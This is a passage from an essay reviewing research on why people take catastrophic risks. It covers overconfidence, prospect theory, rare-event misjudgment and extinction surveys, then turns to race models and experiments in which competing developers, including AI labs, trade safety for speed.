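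The people who decide whether to build a dangerous technology also rarely fit the syndrome. Few are young and unemployed, and most have already won the contests for status that Wilson and Daly had in mind. The theory would apply to them only if they faced a new contest in which coming second was worth little.

### Overconfidence

People can also take ruinous risks without liking risk, if they overestimate their chance of winning. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler argued in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011) that selection could favour this mistake. In their model, two rivals can each claim a prize worth *r*, and each does so only if it believes it is the stronger. If only one claims the prize, it gets the prize without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger gets the prize.

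In a simple version, each rival misjudges the other's strength by a fixed amount, too high half the time and too low the other half. Imagine a newcomer who is slightly overconfident in a population of otherwise unbiased rivals. The extra confidence matters only in close calls, when it tips the newcomer into making a claim it would otherwise have let go. These calls come in two types, which are equally frequent:

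| The newcomer's real position | What the rival does | Average result of claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, but had overrated the rival | Claims half the time, and loses | *r* − *c*/2 |
| Weaker, and had underrated the rival | Always claims, and wins | −*c* |

Adding the two results gives *r* − 3*c*/2, so overconfidence spreads when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the harm from a fight. If the prize is worth 4 and the harm is 2, the newcomer gains 3 in one case and loses 2 in the other, for a net gain of 1. Overconfident individuals collect prizes that timid ones miss, even though nobody would have fought the timid ones for them.

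The result depends on uncertainty. If everyone could judge strength exactly, no one would give way to a weaker rival, and extra confidence would only lead the newcomer into fights it would lose. The result also depends on fights doing fairly little harm relative to the prize. By the same calculation, slight underconfidence does better when the harm from a fight is more than three times the value of the prize. A war that would destroy both sides does more harm than any prize could offset, so selection in such wars would favour caution. Johnson and Fowler suggested that overconfidence which evolved in other contests might still help explain financial collapses and destructive wars today. That is a reasonable guess, but their model does not test it.

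James Marshall and three colleagues objected, in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013), that biologists should distinguish a biased belief from a biased outcome. Players in the model must claim the prize when they think they are stronger, so they can take account of its value only by holding a false belief. Someone with accurate beliefs could do as well by reasoning that a prize this large is worth a try even at poor odds. Evolution could therefore select for bold behaviour without selecting for self-deception.

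People are also not always overconfident relative to a rival, as the model requires. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy showed that people tend to think they are better than others on easy tasks and worse than others on difficult ones. An evolved bias that reverses when the task gets harder is unlikely to be a fixed flaw in human nature, though it could still do damage when leaders think war is easy.

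### How built-in is the taste for risk?

Risk preference, a person's willingness to accept risk, behaves partly like a lasting trait. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of it, including questionnaires, games played for money, and questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking. The questionnaires pointed to a general factor, comparable to general intelligence, that was highly stable among 109 people who took the tests again six months later. But people's answers were only weakly correlated with how they played the games. Someone who calls himself a daredevil may gamble cautiously, so it is not obvious which measure would predict his behaviour in a crisis.

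People's risk-taking can be stable over time without being high. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) that most people in their lottery experiment avoided risk, and avoided it more when the real payoffs were larger.

Twin studies put the heritability of risk tolerance at roughly 30 percent, but measured genes explain much less of the variation between people. In *Genome-Wide Association Analyses of Risk Tolerance and Risky Behaviors* (2019), Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues searched the genomes of about a million people and found 99 regions associated with general risk tolerance. A score that combined the effects of many genetic variants explained at most 1.6 percent of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, which is too weak to help choose a general or a laboratory director. They also found no special role for the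 genes that earlier work had linked to risk-taking. Such studies measure differences between people, so they would not detect a tendency that everybody shared.

Surveys find some patterns that recur around the world. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues measured the preferences of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Men were more willing to take risks than women in most countries, but preferences varied more within countries than between them. *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (2016), by Rui Mata, Anika Josef and Ralph Hertwig, used another survey, of 147,118 people in 77 countries, and found that willingness to take risks declined with age nearly everywhere. In countries with more hardship, such as high infant mortality, people were more willing to take risks and the decline with age was less steep.

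An evolutionary psychologist would expect this, since people have less to lose from a gamble when their future is bleak. An economist might expect it too, without considering evolution. In either case the taste for risk responds to conditions, so it is not hard-wired in Hawking's sense. No survey asked people whether they would gamble with everyone's survival, and being willing to change jobs or ride a motorcycle is weak evidence about that.

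### Minds made for small groups

The mismatch thesis attributes ruinous risk-taking to a poor fit between old minds and new surroundings. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and faced nearby, immediate dangers. On this view, their descendants respond strongly to an angry face but weakly to a gradual change in the atmosphere. Wilson's juggernaut theory is one version of the idea. The psychologist Robert Gifford listed the "ancient brain" among 29 obstacles to action on climate change, but added that it can deal with the problem, though not easily.

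*Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* (Varella, Novaes and colleagues, 2025) reviews this debate and rejects both the popular view that people naturally live in harmony with nature and the popular view that humanity is a biologically doomed species. Against the first, it cites evidence that people overused resources long before modern capitalism. Piro hunters in Amazonian Peru, for instance, chose the prey that gave them the best immediate return, including species vulnerable to local extinction. A comparison of 186 societies found no significant association between beliefs about revering nature and how well the environment fared. Small populations, simple tools and the absence of markets seem to have done more to limit the damage. If so, technology makes people more dangerous by removing outside limits, without changing their motives.

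Varella and colleagues reply to the pessimists that evolution also made people cooperative and sensitive to social pressure. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed, in work that won her a Nobel Prize in 2009, that communities have often preserved shared water, forests and fisheries when they could talk, set rules and penalize overuse. People also did not evolve to fly, but they built aircraft by taking the limits of their bodies into account. The review concludes that human nature leans towards neither conservation nor destruction, and that the outcome depends on the situation. That conclusion goes too far, because the review's own evidence suggests that people tend to take short-term gains when nothing stops them, which is a leaning even if it only appears in some situations.

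The mismatch thesis has a different weakness, which is that it is easy to apply after the fact. When people neglect a distant danger, someone can attribute this to their ancestors having had no reason to worry about distant dangers, even if there is another explanation. A perfectly informed person, for example, might do nothing about climate change because most of the harm falls on others and one person's restraint makes almost no difference. To support the thesis, researchers would have to show that people still respond badly when they would bear the whole loss themselves and could prevent it. They would also have to show that the cause is an ancestral way of life rather than a lack of practice with rare events.

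Even without that proof, the idea might be useful if it led to better ways of changing behaviour. Varella and colleagues propose working with evolved motives such as status, disgust and care for one's children. A synthesis of ten meta-analyses, covering 430 studies, found that conventional campaigns raised sustainable behaviour by only 2 to 7 percent compared with control groups. The review argues that prices, infrastructure and institutions can change behaviour much more, but it concedes that few researchers have tested interventions based on evolved motives.

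Changing how a hazard looks can keep people away from it. In Buxton, England, people kept swimming in a bright blue lagoon despite signs warning that the water was toxic, with a pH close to that of bleach. When the authorities dyed it black, most visitors stayed out. This worked because the danger was in one place and could be made to look frightening, which isn't possible with a virus that does not exist yet.

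## How do people misjudge rare disasters?

Overconfidence can bring about a disaster, but people may also misjudge how likely or how bad the disaster would be, as Wilson's juggernaut theory holds. Psychologists have found several such mistakes, but some of them make people fear rare disasters too much.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

A sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100 have the same expected loss, but people do not treat them as equal. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts. The median student considered an even chance of losing $100 only as bad as a certain loss of $42, and so would take the gamble rather than lose $50.

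Prospect theory explains this with two functions. One turns a gain or loss *x* into a subjective value *v*:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss feel more than twice as large as an equal gain. The other function replaces the probability *p* with a decision weight *w*:

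*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so an even chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.45. The sure loss of 50 has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Losing 100 has a value of about −129, which becomes about −59 when multiplied by the weight. The gamble feels less bad than the sure loss, so the person takes it. By the same formulas, this person would accept an even chance of losing 120, an expected loss of 60, to avoid losing 50 for certain.

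Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on the starting point they compare it with. Someone who has lost 50 becomes cautious again after accepting the loss and treating the new position as zero. Until then, they see stopping as a sure loss and another gamble as a chance to get even. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people in this state take gambles they would otherwise refuse. A government that is losing a war may keep fighting because it hasn't accepted its losses. But its leaders may also have worked out, correctly, that they would lose their jobs after any defeat, so a worse defeat would do them little further harm.

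The same formulas predict caution when a loss is unlikely. A 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent, so a certain loss of 1 feels better than a 1 percent risk of losing 100. This helps explain why people buy insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 mostly gambled on likely losses and unlikely gains, and played safe with unlikely losses and likely gains. Prospect theory therefore does not predict that people will ignore a rare disaster when they know the odds.

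The basic findings have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. It replicated 94 percent of the items and 12 of the 13 comparisons on which the theory rests, though some effects were weaker.

The formulas are less useful for very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting function fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey reported both reactions in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993). When participants could insure against a 1 percent chance of losing money, some offered nothing and others offered far more than the expected loss, so an average would not describe either group.

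People may ignore a small risk because they consider each occasion separately. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). They told some people that a single car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing them, and others that a lifetime of trips had about a 1 in 100 chance. About 10 percent of the first group said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 39 percent of the second. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that the same person can find a risk negligible or serious depending on the period it covers.

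### Disasters that have not happened yet

Most people do not learn about risks from a table of odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared reading about a risk with learning about it from experience. They gave 100 students in Haifa a set of choices, including one between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each produced, then made one choice that counted.

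Among the students who read the odds, 36 percent chose the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who pressed the buttons. Across the problems, the button-pressers typically drew only about seven times from each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent risk of loss has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent draws also predicted the students' choices better than earlier ones did, which further reduces the influence of rare events because they have seldom happened recently.

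Each problem had only 25 students in each group, and a point was worth two cents. But *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) confirmed the effect using more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between description and experience averaged about 10 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and by one of the paper's two measures it nearly disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, although some of the gap remained when people's samples matched the true odds.

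A technology that has never failed may still carry a risk of disaster. If that risk is 1 percent each year, there is a 61 percent chance that nothing will happen in fifty years. Fifty safe years are therefore weak evidence of safety. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they rule out only annual risks above about 6 percent. An engineer who knows how the technology could fail may have better evidence than its record provides.

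Because people see only a small sample of ordinary accidents, most experience a given kind less often than its odds would suggest and underestimate the risk, while a few experience it more often and overestimate it. Experience can't lead anyone to overestimate the risk of a disaster that leaves no survivors, because nobody would be left to do so.

### Large numbers

People may also know that a disaster is possible but fail to grasp its size. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some shoppers read that this would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

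The survey also told people what share of all the birds was at stake, which could explain much of this result. The shares were much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent, and about 2 percent, and someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably treat these as nearly the same. The study also appeared in a collection of research sponsored by Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting such surveys after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson, who had helped value the damage for the state of Alaska, argued that a general insensitivity to scale is unlikely.

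Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) replied in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that the usual test is too easy to pass. It checks only whether people offer significantly more for a larger benefit, so a survey could pass if people offered 10 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds. The three researchers could judge whether the increase was large enough in only three studies. Few studies can therefore show how serious the problem is, even if most people do notice scale.

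Slovic and his colleagues found a similar effect with human lives, which they called psychophysical numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), they asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The threshold should not rise if a life is worth the same in both cases, though people may have set a higher standard for the more common disease because they expected the same money to achieve more against it.

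Related research on charity has replicated less well. Slovic and two other researchers reported in 2007 that people gave more to help one named child than to help millions described in statistics. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the work in 2023 with hypothetical donations and found no such effect. At most, this literature shows that concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths, not that large death tolls leave people indifferent.

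### How bad would extinction be?

Human extinction is the extreme case of a large disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first and second outcomes differed more than the second and third. Only 23 percent of this group in Britain and 19 percent in the United States said the difference was greater between 80 percent dying and everyone dying.

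This may not be a mistake. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who judges only by deaths will consider it greater. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original comparison, thought the second was greater because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Whether their absence is a loss is a moral question that experiments cannot settle.

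Some people seem to have overlooked the future rather than dismissed it. When Schubert and colleagues reminded participants of the long-term consequences, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50 percent in Britain and 39 percent in the United States. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a later paper by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, suggests that people value humanity's survival in itself. Participants preferred a small human population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

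People do not seem to think extinction is especially unlikely, either. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. A separate survey of 80 specialists gave a median of 6 percent. These numbers depend heavily on wording, since in an earlier study only about 3 percent of people expected extinction within 100 years. Still, the median estimates are hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that people underestimate great disasters.

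The participants were much less consistent about what to do. In the American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But the median participant said the risk would have to be 30 percent to justify that, and 71 percent named a figure above their own estimate of the risk. At least a third of participants must therefore have fallen into both groups, which means they contradicted themselves. In a later survey that made people rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

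Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. Before asking about extinction, they asked some people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but neither this question nor training in expected value changed how people ranked extinction against other issues. People may give priority to those who are suffering now, or doubt that money spent on preventing extinction would achieve much. They may also find a problem urgent whenever somebody asks about it on its own.

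### Too much fear

Strong emotions can make people nearly indifferent to the odds, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. For a $20 fine, the median answers were $1 and $18. If a disaster is as frightening as the shock, people may pay almost as much to remove a tiny risk as a nearly certain one.

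The evidence for this is mixed. Another experiment in the same paper found that people preferred a kiss from a film star to $50 when the chance of getting either was small, but preferred the money when either was certain. *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project published in 2018, did not reproduce that result.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters had ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Much of the disagreement came from what he called dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the underlying study decades later and found much the same pattern.

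Acting on dread can kill people. After Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found similar harm after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans avoided flying. He estimated that about 350 of them died in road accidents in the next three months because they drove instead, more than the number of passengers killed on the hijacked planes. Jenny Su and colleagues questioned this explanation in 2009. They found that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and thought stress had made people drive worse.

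People can dread a hazard without being wrong about the facts. Slovic found that ordinary people's estimates of how many deaths a hazard causes in a typical year were fairly close to the experts'. People rated nuclear power as risky largely because they were thinking about an exceptionally bad year. Experts mostly judged risk by annual deaths, which are a poor guide to the risk of a technology whose worst accident has not happened.

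### Are these errors irrational?

Gigerenzer documented the harm dread can do, but he is also the best-known critic of the view that people are bad at judging risk. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he argued that researchers often mistake random error, or a sensible response to limited information, for systematic bias.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is a 1978 study in which people overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes. The researchers thought that vivid and widely reported deaths had distorted people's judgement. Gigerenzer replied that random errors in guessing would produce the same pattern. People can underestimate a cause that kills five people a year by at most five deaths, but they can overestimate it by thousands, so random errors will make the average guess too high even if news coverage has no influence.

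The students in Haifa also support his view. Those who never saw the big loss had no reason to suspect it, and they needed more information rather than better reasoning. The way information is presented also matters. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Participants reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases when the problem used percentages, and in 46 percent when it used counts, such as 8 out of every 1,000 women. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs confirmed the improvement, but found that even with counts only about a quarter of answers were correct.

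This defence does not cover everything. People who gamble to avoid a sure loss know all the odds, and at least a third of the Americans in the first extinction survey contradicted themselves about whether the risk was high enough to be the top priority. Rules of thumb are also most useful where people can learn from their mistakes. A person can reasonably ignore most one-in-a-million dangers, because nobody has time to worry about them all, but a government that ignores one such danger for 300 million people should expect about 300 deaths.

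### Which way the errors lean

People can worry too much or too little about a rare disaster, depending on the hazard and how recently it struck, so the research does not show a general tendency towards self-destructive risk-taking. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 percent after a flood and fell back to its old level within about nine years. The flood had barely changed the chance of another one, so residents must have worried too little before it, too much afterwards, or both.

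People could fear a new technology too much or too little. If it resembles something they already dread, as nuclear power resembled the bomb, they may reject it even if it would save lives. If it is useful every day and its worst failure has never happened, they are more likely to trust it too much. Even people who give high estimates of the chance of extinction in surveys could still do this, since they put other problems first.

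The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. A country that closes its nuclear plants out of fear can see the harm and build new ones, although it cannot undo the deaths from pollution. A country that underestimates floods will discover its mistake when the next one comes. But as Bostrom noted, trial and error does not work for a disaster that would end civilization, so neglecting such a disaster would do more lasting harm than fearing it too much, even if both errors were equally common.

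## Does competition make careful people take more risk?

A person who dislikes risk and judges it correctly may still cut corners to beat a rival. In a race, there is a reward for finishing first and being careful takes time, so each side's progress gives the other more reason to take chances. The two developers in the collective trap were not racing, because neither lost anything by being slow.

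### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits any technology where being first brings a large advantage. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's technology then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

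A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which would give it an expected payoff of slightly less than *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind only if

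*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, the safest level that does not tempt the follower to overtake, or complete safety if *D* is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 when *e* is 0.5, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. When *e* is 1, safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 when *e* was 0.5, the follower would overtake, because it could expect almost 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.3 by staying behind.

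The more capable team wins in any case, so the added danger doesn't change who wins. When *e* is 0.5, both teams would be better off if they could make a binding agreement to be completely safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. When *e* is 1, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree.

These percentages depend on how much speed a team can gain by dropping its precautions, compared with the differences in capability between teams, and they are not forecasts. If skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the winner usually has a large enough lead to be safe.

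### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less about one another. The table shows the results of their formulas when *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
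| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals make this race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and more rivals make it less likely to win. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams learn that two of them are close, because taking slightly less care could then decide who wins.

Both results have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats a large field. More information can also lower the risk when losing matters less to teams and they can gain a lot by cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, for example, the risk for two teams is 78 percent if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's.

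In this model the fastest team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A state that is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

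When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut back drastically on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. So whether a government should want its rivals to know its progress depends partly on how much luck the research involves, which the government may not know in advance.

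A large lead can also be dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the paper's model, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A country that strongly dislikes losing may gamble because it has little chance of winning safely.

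In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a disaster caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The later developers in the community of 1,000 could reason the same way.

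### When any one of many can go ahead

Having more actors can be dangerous even when they are not competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want the common good and can each take some step without the others' consent. Each person estimates the value of the step and may be wrong. A harmful step will be taken if the most optimistic person mistakenly thinks it is worthwhile.

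If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each has a 5 percent chance, that is about 40 percent for ten people and 64 percent for twenty. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one of them, Thomas Austin, started a plague by releasing a dozen or two. His motives were only partly public-spirited, since he also wanted rabbits to hunt.

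The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that somebody goes ahead stays closer to 5 percent. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because cautious people cannot show the optimist what he has overlooked.

People who understand the situation can correct for it. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted, much as a bidder who wins an auction should wonder whether he has overpaid. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, people's estimates of an action's value have a typical error of 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for at least 1.

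The same arithmetic applies to good ideas. If ten people each have a 5 percent chance of seeing the merit of an unpopular remedy, the chance that at least one of them will try it is 40 percent. But if everyone must agree, the most pessimistic person can block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Requiring agreement makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo, because a bad experiment that others can stop does limited harm.

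### A technological race in the laboratory

People may not behave like the calculating competitors in models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a technological race. They paired the players and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. An unsafe step also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose a safe step, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average game would last nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

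A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had taken unsafe steps in half the rounds would face a 30 percent risk.

These rules made it very tempting to take a little risk. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always took safe steps would expect 59 units each, and two who always took unsafe steps about 7. But a player who took a single unsafe step against a safe opponent would win the whole prize at a risk of only 10 percent, and so expect about 99. Two players who were always unsafe would do worse than two safe players only when the risk was high. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, they would expect about 61 units each, slightly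 more than if both were safe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded (preregistered) two predictions. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe steps. The data supported neither prediction. On average, players took unsafe steps 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent version and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent version.

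In the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64.0 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were not alike. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to take an unsafe step just after their opponent took one. In one analysis the odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players might have feared losing ground, wanted to retaliate, or simply copied their opponent. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

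The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were further behind were somewhat more likely to take an unsafe step. The effect was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player had taken an unsafe step against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players who were further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

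The researchers also simulated a population in which players imitate successful strategies. When success strongly affected whom players imitated, those who were always unsafe did best at low risk, while at 90 percent risk the most successful players began safely and then copied their opponent. But the simulation matched the experiment best when success hardly affected whom players imitated, so the simulation is weak evidence about why people chose as they did.

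Every player in the experiment had a rival, so without a group that played alone, we can't tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe steps paid more in every round, which could have encouraged people to take them even without a rival. Setbacks also affected only players who won or tied, and harmed no one else. A shared catastrophe might make people more careful, because they would not want to harm others, or less careful, because a rival's recklessness could ruin them anyway. With only two players, each could also see who had been unsafe and respond, which is harder in an industry with many competitors.

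### Contests and rivals

Researchers have studied prize contests for much longer than they have studied technological races. In their summary of tournament experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when it could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The results also vary with the rules and with whether a person has won or lost before.

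Professional weightlifting is a good test because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can separate the risk they chose from how well they lifted. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012) that lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than those at the very top or far behind. This fits the race models, in which a close contest is the most dangerous, better than it fits the idea that desperate people gamble most.

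The evidence from finance is less clear. Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks reported in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996) that managers of American mutual funds who were behind at mid-year increased their funds' volatility more than those who were ahead. Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis in 2001 with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. In 2009 Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele suggested a reason why studies might disagree. They found that managers who were behind took less risk when they were mainly worried about losing their jobs, and more when they were mainly hoping for a bonus.

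Some rivals also want to beat each other for reasons beyond the prize. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff et al., 2016) found that Italian footballers received more yellow and red cards in matches between rival clubs. In American football, a team on its last attempt to gain ten yards usually kicks the ball away, but it can try to keep possession at the risk of handing its opponent a better position. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018), which Kilduff co-wrote, found that teams took this gamble more often against rivals.

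The extra gambling may have been an improvement. The economist David Romer argued in 2006 that professional teams kick far too often and would win more games if they gambled instead. Competition can therefore make timid people bolder without making them reckless. The fouls are better evidence of harm, since they can injure an opponent.

### Scientists in a hurry

The best field evidence that racing lowers quality comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Scientists who publish a structure first get most of the credit. The archive also records objective measures of each structure's accuracy, such as resolution, so readers can judge the quality of the work separately from the importance of its topic.

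Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each structure was likely to attract, using facts that scientists would have known before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them over two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

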